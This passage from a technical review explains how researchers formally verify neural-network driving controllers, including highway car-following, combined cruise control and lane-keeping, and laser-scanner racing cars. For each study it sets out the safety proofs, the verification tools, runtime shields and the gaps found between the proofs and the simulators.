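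The proof does not cover a car whose brake command can speed it up, so Prebet and colleagues changed a setting to make the commands act directly on the acceleration, and trained new networks. This setting was still easy to get wrong, because it takes only a minimum and a maximum acceleration. If a user enters a list of the intended accelerations instead, the simulator spreads the actions between the first two numbers on the list.

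They sided with the specification here because it described the commands clearly. They acknowledge that the simulator is not always the one at fault, and that other projects may have no clear specification to rely on. The mismatch is between the specification and the simulator, and neither has yet been compared with a real car.

### Two networks with clean records

The larger network had two layers of 256 neurons and learned to drive in the simulator's ordinary traffic. The smaller had two layers of 16 neurons, because the verifier's running time grows exponentially with network size. After NCubeV listed the unsafe regions, Prebet and colleagues took a representative state from each and used these states to look for actual crashes in the simulator.

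| | Larger network | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in the checked situations | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Time to find all unsafe regions | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Unsafe regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes in ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes when the front car makes an emergency stop | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The larger network could have avoided all 538 of its crashes in ordinary traffic by braking in time, but it had not learned to do so. Prebet and colleagues attribute this to the simulator. The simulated drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, published in 2000 to study traffic jams, and rarely brake hard. The learning car always had the strongest possible brakes in training, whereas the specification guarantees only a minimum braking strength. The simulator also seems to start its drives from a small subset of the states that the specification allows.

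They changed all of this for the smaller network. At least 80% of its training drives began inside the safe set, and in each round a car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop. They let the network train for up to twice as long. To make the task easier, they also assumed that the rear car always brakes at 5 m/s², as hard as the front car can. The network never crashed in 1,000 test drives behind a car making an emergency stop.

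The two checks covered different numbers of cars and made different assumptions about braking, so the smaller network's higher crash counts do not show that the new training made things worse. The results do show how weak the evidence from crash-free test drives can be. By a standard statistical rule, 1,000 drives without a crash suggest a crash rate below about 0.3%, but only for drives that start the way the test drives did, whereas the verifier covered every permitted start.

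A few of the smaller network's crashes, 181 in ordinary traffic and 40 in the emergency-stop cases, would have happened even if the car had braked immediately, although the proof guarantees that braking is safe. They occurred because the simulator moves cars in short time steps (Euler's method), while the proof treats motion as continuous. If a program moves a car for a tenth of a second at the speed it had when the step began, the stopping distance from 30 m/s comes out as 91.5 metres instead of 90. The error for a front car at 20 m/s is only 1 metre, so the cars end up half a metre too close. With steps ten times as short, these false crashes disappeared, while almost all the crashes caused by the network itself remained.

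### Overriding the network

A network that fails the check may still be usable if something else stops its unsafe actions. The formula that NCubeV uses to check a network beforehand can also check each action during the drive. Prebet and colleagues tried this on the larger network in two ways. A monitor, based on the VeriPhy system, replaces every unsafe action with braking. A shield, based on the Justified Speculative Control method, removes the unsafe actions and takes the highest-scoring action that remains.

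Prebet and colleagues ran 1,000 drives for each combination, all starting inside the safe set. The table shows the average reward (the simulator's score for a drive) and the share of drives that ended in a crash.

| Front car | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 17.63, no crashes | 16.72, no crashes | 17.63, no crashes |
| Emergency stop | 5.44, 99.6% crashed | 16.47, no crashes | 16.47, no crashes |

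In the drives in the bottom row, the front car made an emergency stop and the rear car had only its guaranteed braking. The network, which never crashed in ordinary traffic, hit the front car in 996 of these 1,000 drives. A few lines of arithmetic prevented all of these crashes. In ordinary traffic, the shield did not reduce the reward and the monitor reduced it slightly, probably because the shield can let the car idle where the monitor makes it brake.

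Wherever the simulator and the model disagree, the absence of crashes is an experimental finding and does not follow from the proof. The shield normally checks both that the car is inside the safe set and that the surroundings behave as the model assumes, and it stops intervening if the surroundings don't. The simulator departed from the model so often that the second check would have disabled the shield in most states, so Prebet and colleagues kept only the first. They also had to loosen the speed limits in that check, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range.

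A second group, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, kept the supplied networks and built a safety layer around them. The layer, described in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, makes the car slow down whenever it is closer to the car ahead than the safe distance defined by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules for self-driving cars. The formula for this distance assumes that the rear car accelerates throughout its reaction time and then brakes, so it gives the same distance as the "accelerate" row of the table above. In the dry-road example, the layer would slow the car at 100 metres, where the test of Prebet and colleagues still lets it hold its speed.

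There were 210 crashes in 400 drives without this layer and one crash in 800 drives with it. This comparison somewhat overstates the layer's benefit, because 200 of the 210 crashes came from networks that the organisers had deliberately trained to crash. In a single lane, the ordinary network never crashed, even without the layer.

Bombarda and colleagues also tried a very cautious rule, which assumes that the front car is stationary and the rear car is at top speed. With one decision per second, the ordinary network then covered an average of 80 metres in 100 seconds, compared with 970 metres without the rule. The rule slowed the car until no other car was in view, and the network, back in control, let it roll to a halt. The car never crashed, but it was far too slow for a highway. A version of the rule that also told the car to speed up when the road was clear covered 1,440 metres, again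 without a crash.

Bombarda and colleagues used a model checker to prove that their layer always issues the command "slower" when the distance is too short, which is a narrower result than the theorem of Prebet and colleagues. Whether the car then stops in time depends on the distance formula and the simulator. In the simulator configuration supplied with these networks, "slower" only lowers the target speed.

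Another way to study such a car is statistical model checking, which estimates from many simulated runs how likely a property is to hold. *On The Road Again (Safely)* (Betancourt and Castiglioni, 2025) uses this method to analyse how well a controlled vehicle's behaviour withstands disturbances, modelling a highway with one such vehicle in a tool called Stark. The estimate can cover traffic too complicated for a proof, but it cannot rule out a rare failure.

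### Cars that the proof leaves out

With a single lane, no car can cut in. On a road with several lanes, if a car at 20 m/s pulls in 30 metres ahead of one at 30 m/s, the rear car is immediately outside its safe set, and the theorem no longer applies to it. Prebet and colleagues call the two-car problem the core question even for roads with several lanes, which is reasonable because the same distances matter once both cars are in the same lane. But a proof for several lanes would also have to show that every car entering a lane leaves enough room, and that depends partly on other drivers.

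Bombarda and colleagues tested a three-lane road, and their only crash with the safety layer happened there. The network receives data on only the four nearest cars in front. In the crash, all four were in other lanes, so the car directly ahead was missing from the data until the controlled car overtook one of them, and by then it was too late to brake. The crash occurred at one decision per second, and 100 drives of the same kind at two decisions per second had no crashes.

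The proof concerns two cars, but the network's input can include three more in front of them. To check the smaller network, Prebet and colleagues assumed that each car ahead was slower than the next one in front of it. Such traffic spreads out, so the front car can always avoid a collision. In a highway jam, however, fast cars close in on slow ones. If the front car hits the end of a queue, it can stop far more abruptly than its brakes would allow. If it stopped instantly, the rear car in the dry-road example would need 95 metres to brake safely instead of 55.

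The sensor's range also limits the safe speed. In the simulator, the network receives no data on cars more than 200 metres away. On the slippery road, a car driving at 30 m/s towards a stationary vehicle needs 185 metres to stop if it brakes immediately and 215 if it first holds its speed for a second. It could therefore pass the last safe point for braking before the vehicle appeared in the network's data. With a one-second reaction time, the speed limit on that road would have to be about 28 m/s, or 100 km/h. On the dry road, 200 metres is enough up to about 39 m/s, just below the simulator's highest target speed of 40.

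## How is one controller checked over a range of speeds, curves and disturbances?

The proof for car-following assumes a straight road. A car that also steers must handle curves, and how fast it can take them depends on the grip of its tyres. Nenchev and colleagues built a framework for such a car, called CoCoSaFe, in which two controllers run together. An adaptive cruise control sets the acceleration and keeps a distance from the car ahead, while a lane-keeping assistant controls how sharply the car turns.

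### From a domain to a region of numbers

Five numbers describe the state: the car's own speed $v$, the front car's speed $v_T$, the gap $h$ between their bumpers, the car's distance $d$ from the lane centre and its heading $\theta$. The operating domain limits these numbers, the two controllers' commands and the surroundings.

| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Speed of either car | 1 to 130 km/h |
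| Gap | 5 to 200 metres, and at least 0.8 seconds of driving at the current speed |
| Own acceleration | −4 to 2 m/s² |
| Front car's acceleration | −2 to 1 m/s² |
| Distance from the lane centre | Up to 2 metres to either side |
| Curvature of the car's path | Up to 0.15 per metre, left or right |
| Direction of the road | Up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) to either side |
| Friction between tyres and road | 0.8 |

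Curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the turn, so 0.15 per metre means a radius of 6.7 metres, which is close to full steering lock. If $\theta_r$ is the direction of the road and $\kappa$ the curvature of the car's path, the gap, the offset and the heading change at the rates

$$\dot h = v_T - v, \qquad \dot d = v\,(\theta - \theta_r), \qquad \dot\theta = v\,\kappa$$

Both controllers issue a new command every 0.2 seconds.

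The domain is milder than it looks because the table limits the front car's braking to 2 m/s², although a friction of 0.8 would allow almost 8. This excludes an emergency stop by the front car, which was the main case in the highway proof. Suppose the controlled car is driving at 30 m/s behind a front car at 20 m/s, and immediately brakes at 4 m/s². A gap of about 36 metres is then enough to respect the limits in the table. If the front car could also brake at 4 m/s², the gap would have to be about 68 metres.

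The other mild entry is the limit of 2 metres from the lane centre. A car 1.8 metres wide that is 2 metres off centre is still in its lane only if the lane is at least 5.8 metres wide. In a 3.5-metre lane, the car could satisfy this condition with most of its width in the next lane.

### A contract between speed and steering

Neither controller can guarantee safety alone. The lane-keeping controller cannot hold the car in a curve if the car may travel at any speed, and the cruise control cannot choose a safe speed if the steering may turn arbitrarily sharply. Analysing both at once would mean computing safe sets in all five state variables. Nenchev and colleagues instead use an assume-guarantee contract, in which each controller's proof relies on a stated guarantee about the other.

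The lane-keeping assistant promises to keep the curvature within its limits. The cruise control promises to keep the speed between 1 and 130 km/h and low enough for the current curvature. A car with speed $v$ on a path of curvature $\kappa$ needs a sideways acceleration of $v^2\kappa$, and its tyres can supply at most $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². The speed limit is therefore

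$$v \le \sqrt{\frac{\mu g}{\kappa}}$$

The next table shows this for the three curvatures at which Nenchev and colleagues plot their safe sets. They use only a friction coefficient of 0.8, and the last column adds a slippery road with half that friction.

| Curvature (per metre) | Radius | Top speed, friction 0.8 | Top speed, friction 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 167 m | 130 km/h | 92 km/h |
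| 0.06 | 17 m | 41 km/h | 29 km/h |
| 0.15 | 6.7 m | 26 km/h | 18 km/h |

Halving the friction coefficient from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers every speed limit by 29% and limits braking to 3.9 m/s², slightly less than the 4 m/s² in the domain. The contract also does not account for the fact that, even at a friction coefficient of 0.8, a car at the speed limit for its curve uses all its grip for turning and has none left for braking. To brake at 4 m/s² in the tightest curve, it would have to enter at about 24 km/h instead of 26 km/h.

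Two promises that depend on each other can lead to circular reasoning, where each proof assumes what the other is supposed to establish. Nenchev and colleagues argue that their contract avoids this because each proof needs only a range for the other controller's variable. The cruise control has to be safe for every permitted curvature, however the steering chooses it, and the lane-keeping assistant has to be safe at every permitted speed. If both pass, the combined car stays inside the whole domain, according to their theorem. A manufacturer who updates only the cruise control has to repeat only that proof and the contract check.

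### One safe set for each slice

With the contract in place, the cruise control's state has three variables ($v$, $v_T$ and $h$) and the lane-keeping assistant's has two ($\theta$ and $d$). Nenchev and colleagues compute the largest safe set for each. The algorithm starts with the whole domain and removes every state from which no permitted command is certain to keep the car inside. It then repeats this check on the remaining states, because removing some states can leave others with no command that is certain to keep the car within the set. When a pass removes nothing, the remaining states form the safe set.

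The cruise control's safe set depends on the curvature, so Nenchev and colleagues divide the curvature range into slices and compute ten sets. Throughout each slice, they use the set for the sharpest curve, which is the smallest and therefore conservative. For example, the speed limit would be 41 km/h throughout a slice from 0.045 to 0.06, although the gentlest curve in it allows 48 km/h. Narrower slices would exclude less of the domain unnecessarily but require more sets.

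Lane-keeping depends on speed in a similar way. In the 0.2 seconds between two commands, a heading error of 0.1 radians moves the car half a centimetre sideways at 1 km/h and 72 centimetres at 130 km/h. This controller has thirteen sets, each covering a speed range of about 10 km/h and computed for the highest speed in that range. The set for 130 km/h would be valid at all speeds, but it would exclude many states that are safe in slow traffic.

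Each set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and each face corresponds to one linear inequality. For cruise control, the set at the low end of the curvature range has 79 inequalities and took 0.2 minutes to compute. The set at the sharpest curvature has 546 inequalities and took 6 minutes, although it encloses far fewer states. For lane-keeping, the shape gets simpler as the set shrinks, from 74 inequalities at the lowest speed to 8 at the highest, and each set took about half a minute. Engineers only have to compute the sets once and can then reuse them for every controller they want to check.

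The safe set's flat faces also make the network easier to check than in the highway case, where the condition contained squared speeds. Here the next state is a linear function of the current state and the command, so the condition that the next state is in the safe set is a list of linear inequalities.

The set for each slice assumes a single curvature, and the one-step check uses the same curvature before and after the step, but a road can bend more sharply from one moment to the next. A car at 130 km/h on an almost straight road needs 7 seconds and 156 metres to slow down to 26 km/h for the tightest curve, so its controller needs information about the curve well in advance. Nenchev and colleagues suggest adding the road ahead to the state, which requires more variables. The steering half of the domain also has no friction limit, so it allows the lane-keeping assistant to command the tightest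 turn at 130 km/h, which would take 25 times the available grip. The separation into two proofs is therefore convincing only where the curvature changes slowly enough for the car to adjust its speed in time.

### Seven controllers, one of them a network

Nenchev and colleagues checked four cruise controls and three lane-keeping assistants, all written in C++. They ran the one-step check on the code itself with a bounded model checker, a tool that explores every path through a program up to a fixed number of loop repetitions. All runs used the same driver settings, with a desired speed of 130 km/h and a desired gap of 1.8 seconds.

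| Controller | Task | Result | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Distance | Counterexample | 3.0 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Distance | Counterexample | 5.1 |
| Model-predictive | Distance | Proved | 6.1 |
| Neural network | Distance | Counterexample | 21.4 |
| Proportional-integral | Lane | Counterexample | 2.5 |
| Geometric (Stanley) | Lane | Counterexample | 4.9 |
| Model-predictive | Lane | Proved | 7.8 |

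The neural network controller has one layer of 30 ReLU neurons and 151 parameters. It was trained partly by imitating recorded driving and partly with rewards for safety, efficiency and comfort. Despite the network's small size, plain model checking reached the one-hour time limit for every safe set. The model-predictive cruise control has 5,521 lines of code and passed in six minutes. Its code lists 348 regions with a simple formula for each, so the tool can go through them one by one. Nobody has written out such a list for the network, whose 30 neurons have about a billion combinations of active and inactive states.

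Nenchev and colleagues avoided the time limit by splitting the task into three parts. They first ran the complete program, with the real network, on two chosen states, which took about five minutes each. They then replaced the network with a dummy network of three neurons with random weights, and spent 10.4 minutes checking the surrounding code for errors such as overflows and bad memory access. Finally, they gave the real network and the safe sets to the solver Marabou, which found a counterexample in one minute.

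Most of the 21.4 minutes therefore went to the 1,672 lines of code around the network. This work is worthwhile because a proof about the network is no help if the program loads the wrong weights or misreads the output. But the split assumes that the dummy exercises all the code the real network needs.

### Why five of them failed

In every counterexample for a cruise control, the front car brakes, the time gap is short and the controlled car brakes too little. Nenchev and colleagues attribute this largely to missing information. The proportional controller uses only the car's own speed and the gap to the front car. It aims for the speed at which the current gap would last 1.8 seconds, up to the driver's desired speed. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, presumably a misprint, and would make the car accelerate when it is too close.) At 30 m/s and 120 metres behind a car that is barely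 moving, the gap lasts four seconds, so the controller accelerates. But the car needs about 115 metres to slow down, and after one more step of acceleration it can no longer do so in time.

The Intelligent Driver Model and the network also use the front car's speed, and in their counterexamples both brake almost as hard as the domain permits. The check is very strict at the edge of the largest safe set, where only the strongest braking may keep the car inside. A controller that fails there may still be safe from a smaller set of starting states. As on the highway, a car that leaves the safe set does not necessarily crash and may only end up outside its domain, for instance with a time gap of 0.7 seconds.

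The two lane-keeping assistants failed by steering too gently at high speed when the car pointed well away from the road's direction. One of them, the Stanley controller, needed only a different setting. It steers by the heading error plus $\arctan(kd/v)$, where $d$ is the distance off centre, $v$ is the speed and $k$ is the adjustable setting. At 30 m/s and 1 metre off centre, the added angle is 3.8 degrees for $k = 2$ and 7.6 degrees for $k = 4$. Nenchev and colleagues found a counterexample for $k = 2$ and a proof for $k = 4$.

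The model-predictive controllers were the only ones to pass as first tuned. At each step, they solve a small optimisation problem that contains the same equations of motion and domain limits as the safe sets. They also receive the front car's current acceleration or the direction of the road. Their safety in the model is unsurprising because they were designed around it, but the proof does establish that thousands of lines of generated code implement the design correctly.

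The study's only result for a neural network is therefore one refuted cruise control. None of the lane-keeping assistants was a neural network. Nenchev and colleagues list city driving and bad weather as cases still to study. They assume perfect perception, so every controller receives the exact gap, speeds and lane position. The safe sets can also be used for monitoring while the car is running.

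### A car in a cross-wind

A much simpler study includes sensor error in the domain. *Vehicle*, a 2025 conference paper by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, proves that a car with a neural network controller stays on a straight road in a gusty cross-wind. The road is 6 metres wide, and the car starts in the middle. At each time step, the wind speed may change by up to 1, and the sensor may misjudge the car's sideways position by up to 0.25 metres. The network receives the current and previous sensor readings and outputs a change in sideways speed.

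Let $w$ be the wind speed, $p$ the position, $s$ the sensor reading, $v$ the car's own sideways speed and $c$ the controller. One step of the model is

$$w' = w + \delta, \qquad p' = p + v + w', \qquad s' = p' + \varepsilon, \qquad v' = v + c(s', s)$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the wind and $\varepsilon$ the sensor error. The network has to satisfy

$$|\,c(x, y) + 2x - y\,| < 1.25 \quad \text{whenever } |x| \le 3.25 \text{ and } |y| \le 3.25$$

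for a current reading $x$ and a previous reading $y$. In other words, its output must stay within 1.25 of $y - 2x$. This formula is the same as $-x - (x - y)$, which steers back by the measured offset and also cancels the drift since the last reading.

A short calculation shows why this is enough. Write the network's output as $y - 2x + r$, where $r$ is its deviation from the formula. If we substitute this into the model, the old positions and speeds cancel, and the next position is

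$$p_{t+1} = \delta_{t+1} - 2\varepsilon_t + \varepsilon_{t-1} + r_t$$

The wind contributes at most 1 metre, the two sensor errors at most 0.5 and 0.25, and the network less than 1.25. These add up to less than 3 metres, half the width of the road. The next reading is then within 3.25 metres, so the condition on the network applies again. By induction, the car stays on the road for a trip of any length.

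The same calculation shows how a change in the domain affects the network. On this road, the permitted deviation is 3 metres, minus the largest wind change, minus three times the largest sensor error. If the sensor error doubles to 0.5 metres, the permitted deviation falls from 1.25 metres to 0.5. The model treats the car as a point. If a car 2 metres wide had to stay entirely on the road, the permitted deviation would be only 0.25 metres, even with the original sensor error.

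### Joining the two proofs

The arguments about the road and the network require different tools. Daggitt and colleagues proved the first in Agda, an interactive theorem prover that checks each step of a proof written by a person. Agda can handle induction over trips of any length, but large networks are impractical to represent in it. Marabou can check the network but cannot be used to prove claims about trips.

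The two tools also use different scales. The Agda proof uses metres, while the network's inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a reading of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a link between the two the embedding gap. An engineer who translates the condition by hand may make a mistake that neither tool can detect.

The Vehicle language lets the engineer write the condition once, in metres. A compiler then turns it into two queries for Marabou, one for outputs that are too high and one for those that are too low. If Marabou finds no solution to either, the condition holds, and Vehicle exports it to Agda as a fact about the network. The export also records a digital fingerprint of the network file, so the Agda proof fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it again. The compiler can also turn the condition into a penalty for training, which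 makes the network more likely to satisfy the condition but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues admit that the network in the first version of their study, *Vehicle* (2022), was complete overkill, with over 20,000 neurons. The formula $y - 2x$ could replace the network. The model also lets the wind and the car's sideways speed grow without limit, and the network may have to change that speed instantly by up to 11 metres per time step, which no real car could do. Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy and suggest that a more realistic car would also have to reach waypoints and avoid obstacles.

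Agda accepts Marabou's result without checking it, because Marabou does not yet produce a certificate that Agda could check. Daggitt and colleagues have proved that the compiler correctly translates conditions into queries, but not that it correctly exports them to Agda. Their proofs also treat the network's numbers as exact, whereas a computer rounds them to between 4 and 32 bits. Such rounding has already caused some network verifiers to give wrong results.

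## How does the shape of the course change the proof for a car that steers by laser scanner?

The controllers in the car-following and lane-keeping studies receive gaps, speeds and positions directly. The racing car that Ivanov and colleagues studied has only a laser scanner, and its network steers by the distances to the surrounding walls. These distances depend on the shape of the course, so a proof about the car has to include a model of the walls.

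### The car and the corridor

The car is a one-tenth-scale model from F1/10, an autonomous racing competition. It can reach 40 mph, but in the study it runs at constant throttle, which limits it to 2.4 m/s. The course is a square of corridors with a 90-degree right turn at each corner. The network receives a laser scan ten times a second and outputs a steering angle of up to 15 degrees to either side.

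The motion follows the bicycle model, which replaces each pair of wheels with a single wheel. The state consists of the position $(x, y)$, the speed $v$ and the heading $\theta$. With the constants that Ivanov and colleagues measured for their car, a steering angle $\delta$ gives

$$\dot x = v\cos\theta, \quad \dot y = v\sin\theta, \quad \dot v = 1.633\,(2.4 - v), \quad \dot\theta = \frac{v}{0.45}\tan\delta$$

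where 0.45 metres is the distance between the axles. At top speed and full lock, the car turns at 82 degrees per second on a circle with a radius of 1.7 metres. It therefore needs at least eleven commands to get round a corner, and it travels 24 centimetres between one command and the next.

The full bicycle model also has a slip angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel. Ivanov and colleagues set it to zero because most verification tools cannot handle the inverse tangent in its formula. The formula gives 7.6 degrees at full lock, which is not negligible, but they saw no significant difference in the model's predictions.

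The proof covers seven seconds, or 70 commands. Wherever the car starts in the 20-centimetre strip, it must stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls.

### What one ray measures

Suppose the car is in the square where two corridors meet. The left wall is $d_l$ metres to its left, and the end wall is $d_f$ metres ahead. The inner corner of the turn is behind the car on the right, $d_r$ metres to the side and $d_b$ metres back. Angles are measured from the direction of the first corridor, with left as positive. If the car has heading $\theta$, a ray that leaves the scanner at angle $\alpha$ to the car points in direction $\varphi = \theta + \alpha$.

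A ray that travels $y$ metres gets $y\cos\varphi$ metres forward and $y\sin\varphi$ metres to the left. It hits the end wall when $y\cos\varphi = d_f$, so the scanner measures $d_f/\cos\varphi$. The same argument for the other three walls gives

$$y = \begin{cases} d_l/\sin\varphi & \text{if } \varphi > \varphi_L \quad \text{(left wall)} \\ d_f/\cos\varphi & \text{if } -90^\circ < \varphi \le \varphi_L \quad \text{(end wall)} \\ d_b/(-\cos\varphi) & \text{if } \varphi_R < \varphi \le -90^\circ \quad \text{(near wall of the next corridor)} \\ d_r/(-\sin\varphi) & \text{if } \varphi \le \varphi_R \quad \text{(right wall)} \end{cases}$$

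Here $\varphi_L$ is the direction of the outer corner, where the left wall meets the end wall, and $\varphi_R$ is the direction of the inner corner. In the model, a ray that meets no wall within 5 metres returns 5 metres, because the real scanner was unreliable beyond that distance.

Dividing by a cosine makes the readings of rays almost parallel to a wall very sensitive to the car's heading. If an end wall is 1 metre ahead and the car turns by one degree, the reading of a ray that pointed straight at the wall changes by 0.15 millimetres. The reading of a ray 70 degrees to the side increases from 2.92 to 3.07 metres, about a thousand times as much.

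The inner corner causes a different problem just before the junction, because it hides part of the next corridor. Suppose both corridors are 1.5 metres wide and the car is in the middle of the first, 1 metre short of the inner corner. A ray that just hits the right wall at the corner measures 1.25 metres. If the car turns very slightly left, the ray clears the corner and measures 3.1 metres to the end wall, a jump that no smooth formula can describe.

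### Why corners and rays multiply the work

If a laser ray hits the end wall from every state in a reachability tool's current set, one formula is enough to calculate the ray's length. If it hits the end wall from some states and the left wall from others, the tool has to follow both cases, and each can lead to a different steering command and next set. Ivanov and colleagues call each sequence of cases a path, and the tool verifies every path separately.

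The number of undecided rays depends on how close together the rays are. Because of a hardware problem, the study used only a 230-degree part of the scan. With 21 rays, neighbours are 11.5 degrees apart, so if the heading is uncertain by one degree, a given corner leaves a ray undecided only about 9% of the time. The full scan has 1,081 rays a quarter of a degree apart, so each visible corner leaves about four rays undecided in every round. A tool that treats these four rays separately must check 16 combinations, although only five are geometrically possible because the corner must lie somewhere in the sequence of rays. In general, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of rays.

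The shape of the course determines how many corners it has. Ivanov and colleagues note in the first version of their study that the junction is the worst case on this course because rays can reach four walls there. Straight stretches have fewer. A T-junction or a parked obstacle would add walls and corners. A different corridor width needs no new formula, but it changes every distance, so the proof has to be repeated. A network proved only on right turns also needs a separate proof for left turns.

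### Ten proofs out of twelve

Ivanov and colleagues trained their networks with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. In reinforcement learning, a network tries out actions and receives rewards. DDPG trains a second network, the critic, to predict the future reward of each action, and TD3 uses two critics to make training more stable. The car gained 10 points for every step without a crash and lost 100 for a crash. It also lost 0.05 times the square of the steering angle, to encourage smooth steering that would be easier to verify. At the maximum steering angle, this penalty is 11.25 points, more than the car gains for the step. Ivanov and colleagues turned the penalty off in corners, where it could have caused training to settle on a poor solution.

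For 21 rays, they used each algorithm to train three networks with two layers of 64 neurons and three with two layers of 128. They used the original Verisig because they could not express the laser model in the other tools. To limit the approximation error, they cut the 20-centimetre strip into slices 5 millimetres wide and ran a separate proof for each. When that failed, they tried slices of 2 millimetres and then 1 millimetre. The last two columns of the table give the results of ten drives with the real car in each of two settings.

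| Network | Slice width | Hours per slice | Safe drives, reflective surfaces covered | Safe drives, corridor unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 1 | 2 mm | 1.1 | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 2 | 5 mm | 1.6 | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 3 | not proved | – | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 1 | 2 mm | 4.7 | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 2 | 2 mm | 4.5 | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 3 | not proved | – | 9 | 0 |
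| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 1 | 5 mm | 1.3 | 8 | 9 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 2 | 5 mm | 2.2 | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 3 | 5 mm | 2.4 | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 1 | 5 mm | 6.4 | 9 | 9 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 2 | 5 mm | 5.9 | 9 | 5 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 3 | 5 mm | 3.8 | 9 | 9 |

Ten of the twelve networks were safe from every starting position in the strip. The table gives the average time per slice, so the slowest network's 40 slices add up to about 255 hours, although an 80-core machine can work on many slices at once. The network itself accounted for only 8% to 20% of the time, and the car's motion and the laser model accounted for the rest.

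In simulation, the DDPG networks that needed thin slices or could not be verified took very different routes after tiny changes in the starting position. Such a network spreads a small starting set over a large area, which leaves more rays undecided. Network size mattered less, since Verisig verified all three large TD3 networks with the widest slices but failed on a DDPG network with half as many neurons per layer.

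Verisig could handle only about 40 rays, less than 4% of a full scan. With 41 rays and 64 neurons per layer, it completed 98 of the strip's 100 slices, each 2 millimetres wide. Ivanov and colleagues stopped the other two after 24 hours, so 4 millimetres of the strip remain unproved. Verisig failed altogether on the larger network with 41 rays and on both networks with 61 rays.

### The real corridor had shiny surfaces

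Ivanov and colleagues drove the real car in a corridor with the same dimensions as the modelled one. They first compared scans from the stationary car with the model's predictions. More than 90% of the rays that returned normally were within 5 centimetres of the prediction, and the researchers attributed the larger errors to imprecise measurement of the car's orientation.

The main difference was that some surfaces in the real corridor were reflective. A ray that hits such a surface can bounce away without returning to the scanner, so the scan shows no obstacle in that direction. A wall 1 metre away can appear as 5 metres of open space. The laser model does not include such readings, so the proof does not cover them.

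After Ivanov and colleagues covered most of the reflective surfaces, 109 of 120 drives were safe. They conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour in this setting. The drives support the laser model, but they provide little evidence that a proof for a particular network is beneficial, because the two networks without a proof drove safely in 19 of 20 runs and the ten with one did so in 90 of 100.

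In the unmodified corridor, 72 of 120 drives were safe. One DDPG network with a complete proof crashed in all ten of its drives. The training algorithm seems to have mattered more than the proof, as the TD3 networks drove safely in 50 of 60 runs and the DDPG networks in 22 of 60. Ivanov and colleagues take the need for thin slices as a sign that a network is sensitive to its inputs. Consistent with this, the networks proved with 5-millimetre slices did better than the others. But six of these seven used TD3, and the one DDPG network among them had two safe drives. Ten drives per network are too few to determine whether the training algorithm or sensitivity to inputs explains the difference.

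Removing five random rays around the corner reproduced the failures in simulation. The two DDPG networks tested this way drove safely in 24% and 51% of the simulated runs, and the two TD3 networks in 75% and 83%. On the real car, the same networks drove safely in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of ten, respectively. The order is the same, which is good evidence that missing rays caused the crashes.

Ivanov and colleagues identified the fault but could not train a network that coped with missing rays, even when they varied the starting conditions in training and added measurement noise. A missing ray changes a reading by metres, far more than ordinary noise does. They suggest trying networks with memory, which could use earlier scans to predict what the next one should contain. A later study, *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), tests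 a safety monitor on a small DDPG network from this work with three or five rays missing.

### A robot that never turns its scanner

The geometry becomes much simpler if the scanner always points in the same direction. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) assumed this for a robot, such as a quadrotor that never rotates, moving among polygonal obstacles. The direction $\varphi$ of each ray is then fixed, so $\cos\varphi$ is constant and the reading depends linearly on position as long as the ray keeps hitting the same edge.

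Sun and colleagues divide the floor plan into regions. Within each region, every laser always hits the same edge, so a single linear formula gives the whole scan. To find the boundaries, they draw a line backwards from each corner of an obstacle along the direction of each laser until it meets another obstacle. When the robot crosses one of these lines, the laser switches from passing on one side of the corner to passing on the other.

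For each pair of regions, a solver determines whether the network can take the robot from one to the other in a single step. The method removes all regions that contain obstacles and then, much as in the safe-set computation of Nenchev and colleagues, repeatedly removes any region from which the robot might leave the remaining ones. A robot that starts in any region left at the end will never hit an obstacle. This guarantee is much stronger than that of the 2020 study, which covers seven seconds, but it requires linear motion and ReLU neurons.

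The timings show separately how the shape of the course and the number of rays affect how long the proof takes. The table gives the number of regions for three floor plans.

| Obstacle and boundary corners | 8 lasers | 38 lasers | 118 lasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 111 | 1,851 | 17,237 |
| 10 | 136 | 2,254 | 20,343 |

With 12 corners and 298 lasers, the floor plan has 142,487 regions, which took 87 seconds to compute. Adding a quarter more corners increases the number of regions by about a fifth, whereas tripling the lasers increases it about ninefold. The number of lasers therefore affects the number of regions more than the number of corners does, at least for simple floor plans like these.

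Drawing the regions takes less computation than checking which moves between them are possible. Checking every ordered pair among 142,487 regions would take about 20 billion solver calls. Sun and colleagues reduce this number by merging regions into groups and ruling out moves to a whole group at once. They also work out beforehand which neurons can be active together in each region. For a network with 32 neurons, only 11 of the 4.3 billion combinations were possible in the region they examined. With this preparation, one check on a network of 102 neurons in a single layer took 7 seconds. Without it, the solver timed out after an hour. The preparation becomes slow for larger networks, taking almost two and a half hours for 702 neurons.

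The method does not work for the racing car, which has to turn at corners. When the heading changes, every ray changes direction, the dividing lines rotate, and the readings are no longer linear in the state. Sun and colleagues also assume exact laser readings and leave sensor errors to future work.

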